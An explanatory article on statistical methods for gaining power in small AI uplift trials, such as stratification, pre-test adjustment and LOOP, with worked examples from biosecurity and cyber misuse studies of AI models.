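# Gaining statistical power without more participants in AI uplift trials: stratification, covariate adjustment and within-participant designs

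## What uplift trials measure, and why small ones miss real effects

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures uplift, which is how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task compared with a stated alternative, such as internet access alone. The usual version is a parallel design, in which researchers randomly assign each participant to one of two groups, called arms. Participants in one arm work with the AI, and those in the other work without it. Graders score everyone's work on the same scale, and the difference between the two arms' average scores is the estimated uplift.

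Researchers have run such trials on programmers, lawyers and customer service staff, but much of the policy interest is in whether a chatbot would help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Trials of such misuse are often small, and in a small trial the ordinary differences between participants can hide the AI's effect. Researchers can recover some precision without adding participants by grouping people by expertise before assigning them (stratification), correcting for scores measured beforehand (covariate adjustment), or having each person work both with and without AI (a within-participant design).

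### Participants, arms and scores

Researchers choose participants to match the threat they are studying. Novices stand in for the many people who might attempt something dangerous without training. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with employees who had no wet-lab experience. For the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal experience. Other trials measure how much AI helps people who already know the field. Anthropic tested PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or defense for the system card, or safety document, that it published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

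Participants in the unaided arm can normally use the internet. Anthropic has justified this choice by arguing that the fair comparison for an AI is the most easily accessible alternative. Participants in the other arm can use the internet plus one or more models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, novices could use several models at will for up to 13 hours. Developers testing their own systems often supply a version without safeguards, because refusals would lower the measured uplift.

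Some trials score how well people carry out a practical task, such as a laboratory procedure or a simulated attack, while others score a written plan. In the Mythos Preview trial, participants had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol, which graders marked against a 96-point rubric. The rubric included 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

These scores inform decisions about release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists uplift trials among the company's evidence on two risk thresholds: whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, and whether it could replace the scarce specialists needed for a new weapon. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company could not rule out a worrying level of help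 from Opus 4 after evaluations that included uplift trials, and it released the model under stricter safeguards. Governments also commission trials. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people on hacking challenges at the research organization RAND for the UK AI Security Institute.

### How large the trials are

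That RAND trial is slightly larger than Active Site's, and both are large for the field. In an earlier RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 36 people planned a hypothetical attack. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 had 100 participants, half of them experts. Many developers have published nothing comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers, though it leaves out the OpenAI study.

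| Trial | Participants | Composition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos pilot, 2025 | 10 | Employees new to laboratory work | *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Contracted participants, with up to two days to write a plan | Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | 21 | 11 with internet only, 10 with AI | Anthropic |
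| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 28 | 6 with internet only, 10 with Claude Opus 4.6, 12 with Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| RAND red-team study, 2024 | 36 | Experts, students and novices in teams of three | Mouton and colleagues |
| OpenAI GPT-4 study, 2024 | 100 | 50 experts, 50 students | OpenAI |
| Active Site laboratory trial, 2025 | 153 | Novices, over eight weeks | *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* |
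| RAND cyber trial, 2025–26 | 157 | Novices and technical participants, half with AI | Aguirre and colleagues |

Anthropic's more recent system cards do not report bigger trials. In June 2026, Anthropic ran one with five three-person teams for Claude Mythos 5. In September, it paired five biologists with AI specialists for Mythos 5.1, and said it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. Yet an outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, concluded that most of Anthropic's judgment about that model rested on exercises in which people probed it.

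### Standard error, power and the minimum detectable effect

How much a trial of a given size can reveal is a matter of arithmetic. Let N be the total number of participants, half in each arm, and let σ be the standard deviation of their scores, roughly the distance between a typical participant and the average. The average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. Each arm has N/2 people, so each arm's average has variance 2σ²/N. The estimated uplift is one average minus the other. The variances of independent quantities add even when the quantities themselves are subtracted, which gives 4σ²/N. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate:

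**Standard error = 2σ/√N**

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as far from zero, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. That puts the bar at 1.96 standard errors. Power is the probability of clearing the bar when a real effect of a given size exists. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, power would be only 50%, since chance would push half of all estimates below the bar. For the customary 80%, the true effect has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Adding 1.96 and 0.84 gives 2.8, and with it the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the trial would detect with 80% power:

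**Minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × 2σ/√N = 5.6σ/√N**

Suppose a trial has 60 participants, 30 per arm, and their scores on a 10-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error is 4/√60, or 0.52 points, and the minimum detectable effect is 1.45 points. An increase in the average score from 4 to 5 with AI would be a serious finding in many settings, but this trial would have about an even chance of detecting it.

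Halving the minimum detectable effect, to 0.72 points, takes 240 people rather than 60, because the minimum detectable effect shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With 60 people, a trial has about 29% power to detect a true uplift of 0.72 points. An estimate from that trial must reach 1.01 points to be significant, so any significant positive result would overstate the true effect by at least 40%.

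In misuse research, the more dangerous mistake is to read a non-significant result as evidence of safety. Suppose the estimated uplift in the 60-person trial is 0.5 points. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, runs from about −0.5 to 1.5 points. The data are compatible with no uplift and with an uplift three times the estimate. Someone who must rule out a dangerous effect should look at the upper end of the interval.

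For unequal arms of n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error is σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). The published comparison of 12 Mythos Preview users with 6 people in the internet-only arm therefore has a standard error of 0.5σ. Its minimum detectable effect is 1.4 standard deviations, or somewhat more because σ must be estimated from so few people, compared with 0.72 in the 60-person example. Anthropic did find significantly better protocols in the Mythos Preview arm, so a very small trial can detect an effect if it is big enough. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. Users of Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures and users of the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, but this is weak evidence that the newer model helped less. Each group had ten people, so if individual counts varied with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error would be 0.9, nearly as large as the difference itself. The Opus 4.5 group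 also had four days to finish instead of three.

Grouping participants into teams reduces the effective sample size further. The 36 people in RAND's 2024 study worked in twelve teams, four with the internet only and four with each of two AI models. Each team produced one plan, so comparing either model with the internet involved only eight plans. By the same formula, the minimum detectable effect was about two standard deviations. Average scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was significant. The models also refused some requests. The study is weak evidence that the models of the time gave no help, though it is evidence against a very large effect from the publicly available versions.

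Even with 157 participants, the RAND cyber trial can detect only large effects when the outcome is pass or fail. The standard deviation of such an outcome is highest, at 0.5, when half the participants succeed, and the minimum detectable effect for the full sample is then about 22 percentage points. On the easiest attack, Aguirre and colleagues estimated an uplift of 18 points for novices, who were only part of the sample, and 5 points for technical participants. Their estimates for completing whole attacks were generally not significant. An 18-point rise in successful attacks by novices would matter a good deal, but a trial of this size cannot establish whether the rise is real.

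### Where the variation comes from

The formula leaves two ways to shrink the standard error: raise N or lower σ. Lowering σ is possible because a participant's score mixes two kinds of variation. Some of it reflects stable differences between people, such as knowledge, laboratory experience or general ability, which would show up again if the same person did a similar task next week. The rest comes from the occasion: a lucky guess, a bad night's sleep, a task that happens to suit one person, a strict grader. If the two parts are independent, their variances add:

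**σ² = σ²(stable) + σ²(remaining)**

Randomization prevents stable differences between participants from systematically favoring one arm, but the arms of any single trial can still differ by chance. Suppose 30 of the 60 participants are experts who score 2 points higher on average than the others. About one random assignment in five puts 18 or more of the experts in one arm. Even if the AI has no effect, an 18–12 split shifts the difference between the arms by 0.4 points, more than half the smallest effect that a 240-person trial could detect.

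Stratification sorts people into groups and gives each arm its share of every group, which removes the stable variation between groups. Covariate adjustment removes the variation predicted by the pre-test score or another characteristic measured beforehand. A within-participant design compares each person's score with AI to the same person's score without it, which cancels all stable differences between people, including those nobody thought to measure.

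The possible gain in precision depends on how much of the variance is stable. In the 60-person example, σ² is 4. If half of that is stable, removing all of the stable part while keeping 30 people in each arm would reduce the standard deviation from 2 to 1.41 points and the minimum detectable effect from 1.45 to 1.02. Reaching that precision without the correction would take 120 people. If only a tenth of the variance is stable, removing it is equivalent to adding fewer than seven participants.

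### Why trials stay small

The obvious remedy is to recruit more people, and some researchers do. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. The 16 studies they discussed, several of them in fields such as medicine and software, had a median of 110 participants. Recruiting is harder for misuse trials. Actual attackers, the people of most interest, will not volunteer, so researchers look for substitutes with the right skills. Researchers also have good reason to vet anyone who will spend days with a model without its safeguards.

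Vetting candidates for skill is slow. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* describes a hacking project, not an uplift trial, in which researchers screened 269 candidates to find 61 qualified participants. At that rate, a trial of 240 would need more than a thousand candidates. Expert time is also expensive. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, a recruitment notice from a Stanford project, offers specialists $2,000 for about ten hours. Increasing a trial from 60 such specialists to 240 would add $360,000 in fees, and in some specialties 240 suitable people may not be available whatever the fee.

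A longer recruitment period makes it more likely that the AI will change before the trial ends. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing far more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Participants who enrolled after such a change would receive a different treatment from those who enrolled before it, even though the treatment had the same name.

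Even when a trial uses a fixed model, that model is soon outdated. The RAND cyber trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and its participants almost never solved the harder challenges, with or without AI. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour with little human guidance, for less than $20 in total. In biology, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed transcripts from Active Site's trial and found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes that had misled participants in mid-2025.

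## OpenAI's 2024 GPT-4 study: stratifying by expertise

The trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is an early example of stratification by expertise. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomized each cohort separately, assigning 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4.

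Biosecurity specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Every participant attempted all five, working alone in a supervised session of up to five hours. The task order was random, so that growing familiarity with the model or the search tools would not favor any one task. Experts then marked the written answers on ten-point scales without knowing who had used GPT-4.

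OpenAI limited the trial to 100 people partly for safety. In every such trial, a new group of people learns something about biological threats, and the company wanted to keep that group as small as sound research allowed. Misuse researchers therefore have a reason to increase precision without adding participants, even when they can afford more.

### The results and the tests

With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points among experts and by 0.25 among students. Completeness rose by 0.82 among experts and by 0.41 among students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

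That verdict depends heavily on the choice of test. OpenAI ran one-sided t-tests, which test only for improvement, on each outcome, for each task, within each cohort. Five outcomes (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty), five tasks and two cohorts made 50 possible comparisons. At the 5% level, 50 tests would produce two or three false positives on average even if GPT-4 had no effect. OpenAI therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. If OpenAI counted all 50, an estimate had to reach about 3.1 standard errors to be significant, compared with 1.64 for a single one-sided test. If GPT-4 had raised scores by a full standard deviation, a very large effect, a single test with 25 people per arm would have detected it 97% of the time, but the corrected test only about two-thirds of the time.

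In a footnote, OpenAI says the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without correcting for multiple comparisons. The article's text gives no standard deviations, but this footnote implies a rough upper limit. If the footnote refers to the experts' 0.88-point difference, that difference was at least 1.68 standard errors, the threshold for a one-sided test with 50 people. The standard error would then be at most 0.52 points. With two arms of 25, the standard error is 0.28 times the standard deviation, so the standard deviation would be at most about 1.9 points.

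How strict a statistical test should be depends on whether a false positive or a missed effect would do more harm. OpenAI points out that conventional methods guard against false positives, but that missing an effect may be worse in a trial meant to give early warning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) instead recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because early studies set precedents. In a two-sided test, that threshold raises the minimum detectable effect by 30%, and a trial would need 70% more people to offset the increase. OpenAI's argument is stronger for misuse trials, though it could have avoided most of the problem by naming total accuracy in advance as its one main outcome.

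The finding about GPT-4 is out of date. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected successors to its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biological weapons.

### How stratified randomization works

Researchers first measure something they expect to predict scores, such as training in the field, and use it to sort participants into strata. Then they randomize within each stratum. If they know the whole sample in advance, a computer can shuffle each stratum's list and assign the first half to the AI arm. Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan (2024), in *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments*, use the example of 100 people, 40 in one stratum and 60 in the other. Shuffling all 100 together guarantees 50 people per arm, but the number from each stratum in each arm varies by chance. Shuffling each stratum separately always puts 20 of the 40 and 30 of the 60 in each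 arm.

Many trials enroll people over weeks, so researchers do not know how large each stratum will be. They then assign people in blocks. A block of four has two places with AI and two without, which can come in six different orders. The computer picks one order at random, the next four recruits in that stratum take the places in turn, and the computer draws a new block. Within a stratum, the arms can never differ by more than two people, even if recruitment stops early. The weakness is that a recruiter who knows the block size can work out the last place in each block and might steer a promising candidate towards it. Researchers therefore conceal the sequence and often vary the block size. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends blocks within strata for any trial with fewer than 500 people. (Many statisticians call the whole procedure "blocking" and use "block" to mean a stratum.)

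Randomizing all 100 participants as one group would have carried about a 1 in 14 chance of putting 30 or more of the 50 experts in the same arm. If experts scored two points higher than students, a 30–20 split of experts would have shifted the comparison by 0.4 points, nearly half the uplift that OpenAI estimated for experts.

### How much precision strata add

When each stratum makes up the same share of both arms, the differences between strata cancel when researchers subtract one arm's average from the other's, and only the variation within strata remains.

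Let R² be the share of the variance in scores that lies between strata. The variance inside them is then σ²(1 − R²). If half of each stratum gets the AI, and the AI helps the strata about equally, the formula for the standard error becomes:

**Standard error with strata = 2σ√(1 − R²)/√N**

In the 60-person example, 30 experts score two points higher on average than the other 30 participants. Each stratum's average is therefore one point from the overall average, so the variance between strata is 1, or 25% of the total variance of 4. Stratification multiplies the minimum detectable effect by √0.75, reducing it from 1.45 to 1.25 points. Without stratification, the trial would need 80 people to achieve the same precision.

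| Share of variance between strata | Gap between two equal strata | Minimum detectable effect with 60 people | Unstratified trial with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 1.45 points | 60 people |
| 5% | 0.9 points | 1.41 points | 63 people |
| 10% | 1.3 points | 1.37 points | 67 people |
| 25% | 2.0 points | 1.25 points | 80 people |
| 50% | 2.8 points | 1.02 points | 120 people |

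The gain depends on the square of the gap, so modest differences between strata add little. It also depends on how participants are divided between the strata. If only six of the 60 participants were experts, the same two-point gap would account for 9% of the variance rather than 25%. OpenAI's strata were probably less distinct than it had planned, because its students were more educated and experienced than it expected, with a median age of 25.

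Even so, stratification is usually worthwhile. *Block what you can, except when you shouldn't* (2020) compares a range of scenarios and finds that the drawbacks are mild at worst, and that even slight success in grouping similar participants outweighs them. One drawback is that each extra stratum leaves slightly less data for estimating the remaining variation. With 60 people and two strata, this effect is negligible. With ten people, it raises the threshold for significance from 2.31 to 2.36 standard errors.

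### Keeping the strata in the analysis

Researchers who stratify properly can still lose the benefit by analyzing the results as if they had not stratified. The usual standard error formula uses the overall standard deviation, which still includes the gap between experts and everyone else. In the 60-person example, it gives 0.52 points when the correct standard error is 0.45. Bai and colleagues show that the "robust" standard errors many economists use have the same fault.

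This mistake is common in medicine. Kahan, Jairath and colleagues (2014), in *The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials*, cite a review in which 63% of trials stratified, but only 26% of those properly accounted for the strata in their main analysis. In a trial they describe of drugs for fluid around the lungs, ignoring the strata inflated the standard errors by 14–15% and reduced power from 80% to 59%.

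The remedy is to calculate the difference between the arms inside each stratum, then average those differences, weighting each by the size of its stratum. The standard error comes from the variation inside the strata. A regression can do the same. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Covariate Adjustment*, a guide for people who run field experiments, recommends regressing the outcome on treatment plus an indicator for each stratum. When every stratum has the same proportion of people with AI, the indicators leave the estimated uplift unchanged and correct only its standard error.

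When the share of participants given the AI differs between strata, ignoring the strata biases the estimate. Suppose 20 of the 30 experts get the AI but only 10 of the 30 others do. Experts then make up two-thirds of the AI arm and one-third of the unaided arm. If experts score two points higher than the others on average, an AI with no effect would appear to raise scores by 0.67 points. Averaging the differences between arms within each stratum removes this bias.

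### Stratifying after the fact, and very small trials

Researchers who have randomized everyone together can still sort people into strata afterwards and average the within-stratum differences as before, provided they measured the relevant characteristic before assignment. Statisticians call this post-stratification, and it usually works almost as well as stratifying in advance. Miratrix, Sekhon and Yu (2012), in *Adjusting Treatment Effect Estimates by Post-Stratification in Randomized Experiments*, show that its disadvantage in variance shrinks with the square of the sample size, so doubling the sample cuts it to about a quarter. In their example with 40 people in four equal strata, the variance of the estimate is 0.15 with no adjustment and 0.11 with post-stratification. Their formula gives 0.10 for strata set up in advance, so adjusting afterwards achieves about four-fifths of the possible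 reduction in variance, even with only ten people per stratum.

The rest of the gain is lost because chance splits some strata unevenly between treatment and control, and comparing three people with one is noisier than comparing two with two. Miratrix and colleagues warn that post-stratification can make an estimate less precise than no adjustment would when there are many small strata that do not predict scores.

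In the smallest trials, there may be nothing to adjust. Take ten people, four of whom have relevant background, and split them at random into two arms of five. There are 252 possible splits:

| How the four divide | Number of splits | Probability | Head start for one arm if background is worth two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two and two | 120 | 48% | None |
| Three and one | 120 | 48% | 0.8 points |
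| Four and none | 12 | 5% | 1.6 points |

Post-stratification can correct a three-to-one split, though the estimate will have about 20% more variance than with an even split. If the split is four-to-none, one arm has nobody with relevant background to compare, so post-stratification cannot correct it. Stratifying in advance allows only the 120 even splits.

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory was this size, with ten employees randomly divided into two groups of five. When the laboratory announced a partnership with OpenAI, it noted that earlier evaluations had tested people only on written tasks. In the pilot, participants had about three days to complete a common procedure at the laboratory bench with harmless materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes no stratification. None of the ten had worked in a wet lab, so the researchers could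 not have stratified by wet-lab experience, but participants could still have differed in scientific education, dexterity or familiarity with chatbots.

On the first attempt, one of the five people with internet alone completed the procedure, compared with three of the five who also had ChatGPT o1. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet group and four in the AI group. A laboratory test confirmed that two people in the internet group and three in the AI group had made the intended product.

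Four of the ten participants succeeded at the first attempt. If the same four would have succeeded in either arm, at least three of them would be in the AI arm in 26% of the 252 splits above, so the first-attempt result proves little. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups. The pilot's researchers concluded that uplift studies should aim for rich description rather than statistical power, since people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation. Description is most of what a trial with ten participants can offer, but in a trial of 60 or 100, researchers can measure some of that variation in advance and remove it from the comparison.

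### Overall uplift and differences between groups

Stratification makes the overall estimate more precise. It does much less for claims about which group the AI helps more, although researchers often stratify to support such claims.

Giving OpenAI's two cohorts equal weight, the average uplift in accuracy is (0.88 + 0.25)/2, or 0.57 points. The difference between the cohorts is 0.88 − 0.25, or 0.63 points. Let σ now stand for the standard deviation within a cohort. With 25 people per arm, the uplift in each cohort has a variance of 2σ²/25, or 0.08σ². To average the two estimates, one adds them and halves the result, which divides the combined variance of 0.16σ² by four. That leaves 0.04σ² and a standard error of 0.2σ. To find the difference, one subtracts without halving, so the variance stays at 0.16σ² and the standard error is 0.4σ, twice as large. If σ was 1.9 points in both cohorts, the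 rough ceiling from OpenAI's footnote, the results look like this:

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift for experts | 0.88 | 0.54 | −0.17 to 1.93 |
| Uplift for students | 0.25 | 0.54 | −0.80 to 1.30 |
| Average uplift | 0.57 | 0.38 | −0.18 to 1.31 |
| Expert uplift minus student uplift | 0.63 | 0.76 | −0.86 to 2.12 |

In OpenAI's study, the estimated uplift from GPT-4 was more than three times as large for experts as for students. The difference is less than one standard error, so the data are also compatible with equal uplift or more uplift for students. Detecting a true difference of 0.63 points with 80% power would take more than 1,100 people.

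If experts and students are tested separately, a significant result for experts and a non-significant one for students would not show that the two effects differ. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends testing the difference itself, with an interaction term in the regression, and says that this takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect. That figure assumes the difference between groups is as large as the overall effect. If it is half as large, the trial needs 16 times as many people. Few misuse trials could recruit on that scale, so researchers should expect their subgroup results to be suggestive at best and should say so, as *Principles and Guidelines* asks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, also calls on evaluators to state what an uplift study has the power to detect. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could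 detect only very large effects.

The two cohorts in OpenAI's comparison also received different treatments, a problem that more participants would not have solved. Experts used a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. By one automated count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. In a sample of conversations that OpenAI read closely, the research-only model also gave longer lists and more numerical detail. The extra uplift among experts could therefore reflect their knowledge, their version of the model, or both. Separating the two would have required giving both versions to people in the same cohort, but OpenAI restricted the research-only model to vetted experts, whom it monitored in person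 at a secure site.

The comparisons within each cohort remain valid because access to AI was assigned at random. The 0.57-point average is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of two different products. It also weights the cohorts equally, which reflects OpenAI's recruitment rather than any estimate of who might attempt an attack. If nine in ten potential attackers resembled the students, the weighted uplift would be 0.31 points, with a standard error about 28% larger than that of the equal-weight average.

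### Stratifying by experience with AI

How well people do with a chatbot depends on their experience using one as well as their knowledge of the subject. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. If the AI arm happens to get more of the experienced users, the trial will overstate how much the model helps a typical participant.

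The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described several ways to deal with this. Some select recruits for their skill with AI or give everyone introductory training. Both approaches make participants more alike, but the trial then measures uplift only among competent users. Others keep a mixed group and stratify by previous AI use, or adjust for it in the analysis. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring both AI literacy and subject expertise before randomization.

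Stratifying by AI experience usually adds less precision than stratifying by expertise, because AI experience mostly affects scores in the AI arm. Suppose half the participants are experienced users who score two points higher with AI but no higher without it. If the spread within strata were the same as in the 60-person example, stratification would reduce the variance of the estimate by about 7%, according to the general variance formula in Bai and colleagues' primer. If experienced users scored two points higher in both arms, the reduction would be the full 25%.

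In OpenAI's trial, around half the students used language models every day, but very few of the experts did. Randomizing the two cohorts separately therefore also balanced some of the variation in AI experience. OpenAI found no relationship between previous use and accuracy, but its groups were too small to rule one out. It had also trained participants to use language models, which may have narrowed any gap between frequent and infrequent users.

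A trial of 60 people has room for two levels of expertise and two of AI experience, which make four strata averaging 15 people each. Adding a third characteristic with three levels would make 12 strata of about five people, too few to divide evenly. Researchers therefore have to choose the characteristics that best predict scores, and a label that sounds plausible may predict them poorly. OpenAI's "students" were more experienced than the name suggests, and in Active Site's laboratory trial, self-reported experience did not predict who would succeed.

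## Online learning experiments: adjusting for pre-test scores

A test taken before random assignment measures ability more directly than a label such as "student" does. Analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) adjusts for the scores themselves, so it keeps the differences within each stratum that would be lost if researchers sorted the scores into strata. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from online learning, where one platform holds records of past work by hundreds of thousands of students and hosts many small randomized experiments.

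### How the adjustment works

In ANCOVA, researchers regress the final score on each participant's arm and pre-test score:

**Final score = constant + uplift × arm + b × pre-test score + error**

Here "arm" is 1 with AI and 0 without. The slope b is the number of extra points on the final task that go with one extra point on the pre-test, among people in the same arm. If one arm happened to do better on the pre-test, the regression removes the head start that the slope predicts:

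**Adjusted uplift = difference in final scores − b × difference in pre-test scores**

With a slope of 0.6, an AI arm that started 0.5 points ahead should finish 0.3 points ahead even if the AI has no effect. An observed difference of 1.2 points therefore becomes an adjusted uplift of 0.9.

The adjusted uplift is still a difference between two averages, but each person's score is now the final score minus b times the pre-test score. Let ρ be the correlation between the two scores within an arm, and let both have variance σ². The new score has variance σ²(1 + b² − 2bρ). That is smallest when b equals ρ, where it comes to σ²(1 − ρ²), and the regression picks approximately that slope. (A pre-test on another scale changes the slope but not the result.) So:

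**Standard error with a pre-test = 2σ√(1 − ρ²)/√N**

In the 60-person example, adjusting for a pre-test that has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome multiplies the variance by 0.64. This lowers the minimum detectable effect from 1.45 to 1.16 points. Without the adjustment, detecting a 1.16-point effect would require about 94 people.

A simpler method is to subtract each person's pre-test score from their final score and compare the average gains. This fixes b at 1, so the variance becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.6, that is 0.80σ², compared with 0.64σ² for ANCOVA. Part of any pre-test score is luck that will not recur, and subtracting the whole score adds that luck to the result. When ρ is below 0.5, gain scores are less precise than ignoring the pre-test. Their variance exceeds ANCOVA's by σ²(1 − ρ)², so they match its precision only when ρ is 1.

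| Correlation | ANCOVA factor | Gain-score factor | Minimum detectable effect, ANCOVA | Minimum detectable effect, gain scores | Unadjusted trial as precise as ANCOVA with 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.45 | 2.04 | 60 people |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.71 | 66 people |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.45 | 80 people |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 94 people |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 118 people |
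| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 167 people |

Clifton, Birks and Clifton (2018), in *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means*, worked through a sleep apnea trial in which patients rated their energy before and after treatment. The two ratings had a correlation of about 0.7. To detect the same effect, a new trial would need 170 patients per arm if it compared final scores, 112 if it compared gains and 87 if it used ANCOVA.

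### How well earlier scores predict later ones

Planners have to guess ρ before they have any data. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials*, used 20 trials to calculate 464 correlations between patients' answers to health questionnaires before and after randomization. The average was 0.50, and half lay between 0.41 and 0.60. The correlations were weaker when more time had passed between the two measurements.

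If a team plans for 80% power by assuming a correlation of 0.7 between pre-test and post-test scores, but the actual correlation is 0.5, it will recruit about two-thirds of the people it needs and have about 64% power. A small pilot gives only an imprecise estimate of the correlation. In one shoulder-pain trial that Walters and colleagues describe, the planners relied on a correlation of 0.5 from a pilot of 24 people, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.75.

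Results from education vary about as much. *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data* (Lin, 2013) cites Peter Schochet's analysis of eight social experiments. Covariates explained more than 30% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation above 0.55, only when the outcome was a standardized achievement test score or medical costs and the covariates included an earlier measure of that outcome. In Lin's own example, which used data on 157 men at a Canadian university, adjusting for high-school grades reduced the standard error of the estimated effect on first-year grades from 0.158 to 0.146, which implies a correlation of only about 0.38.

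Adjustment helped more in a trial of algebra software in 40 Texas schools. In *Effect estimates using publicly available school-level data in a cluster-randomized educational experiment*, Sales, Mann and colleagues (2025) found that adjusting for a pre-test reduced the standard error from 0.211 to 0.168, a 37% reduction in variance. They also tried adjusting for predictions of each school's pass rate on a state test, based on public data. These predictions correlated at about 0.5 with the schools' average results and reduced the variance by 26%, close to the 25% that the formula gives.

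However, the Texas researchers had paired similar schools before randomizing. Accounting for these pairs alone reduced the standard error to 0.146. The pre-test reduced it further, to 0.123, but the pass-rate predictions raised it to 0.161. Strata and covariates often remove the same variance, so a pre-test that mainly separates experts from novices will probably help less in a trial already stratified by expertise.

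### Predictions trained on other students

Teachers use the online platform ASSISTments to assign mathematics homework. Education researchers use it to run experiments, such as comparing text hints with video hints, and the software randomizes students individually. Many of these experiments are small. In one with 294 students, the standard error for the completion rate was about four percentage points, too large to show whether the treatment helped or harmed. But the platform has logs from far more students who were not in the experiment.

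In *Precise unbiased estimation in randomized experiments using auxiliary observational data* (2021), Gagnon-Bartsch, Sales and colleagues trained a neural network on 141,039 students outside the experiments to predict whether a student would complete the next assignment. They then used it to predict the same outcome for each participant in 33 experiments. Because the prediction depends only on work done before randomization, it can serve as a pre-test score without anyone sitting a test. Even a badly biased prediction does not bias the comparison, since randomization gives both arms the same errors on average.

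The researchers first subtracted the prediction from the outcome, which fixes the slope at 1, as gain scores do. Precision improved in 27 experiments, barely changed in four and got worse in two. In one of those two, the loss was equivalent to discarding about 45% of the students. When the researchers estimated the slope from each experiment's own data, precision was never noticeably worse than with no adjustment, and in the best case the gain was equivalent to doubling the sample.

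They estimated the slope with a leave-one-out method, LOOP:

1. Set one student's result aside and fit a model to everyone else's.
2. Use the model to predict how that student would do in each condition.
3. Average the two predictions (if assignment was fifty-fifty) and subtract the average from the student's actual result.
4. Repeat for every student, then compare what is left over in the two arms.

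A student's own result never influences the prediction for that student, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the model is.

The larger test is *Using Auxiliary Data to Boost Precision in the Analysis of A/B Tests* (2023), by Sales, Prihar and colleagues. It covers 227 comparisons between pairs of conditions, from 68 experiments with 38,035 students, and its predictions come from the records of 193,218 other students. The basic version of LOOP adjusted for nine summaries of a student's past performance, using only data from the experiment. ReLOOP adjusted for the outside prediction alone, and ReLOOP+ used both. Compared with a plain difference in averages, ReLOOP+ typically improved precision as much as adding 20% more students would, and as much as adding 80% more in the best case. Compared with LOOP, the outside predictions improved precision as much as adding about 10% more students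 would, on average.

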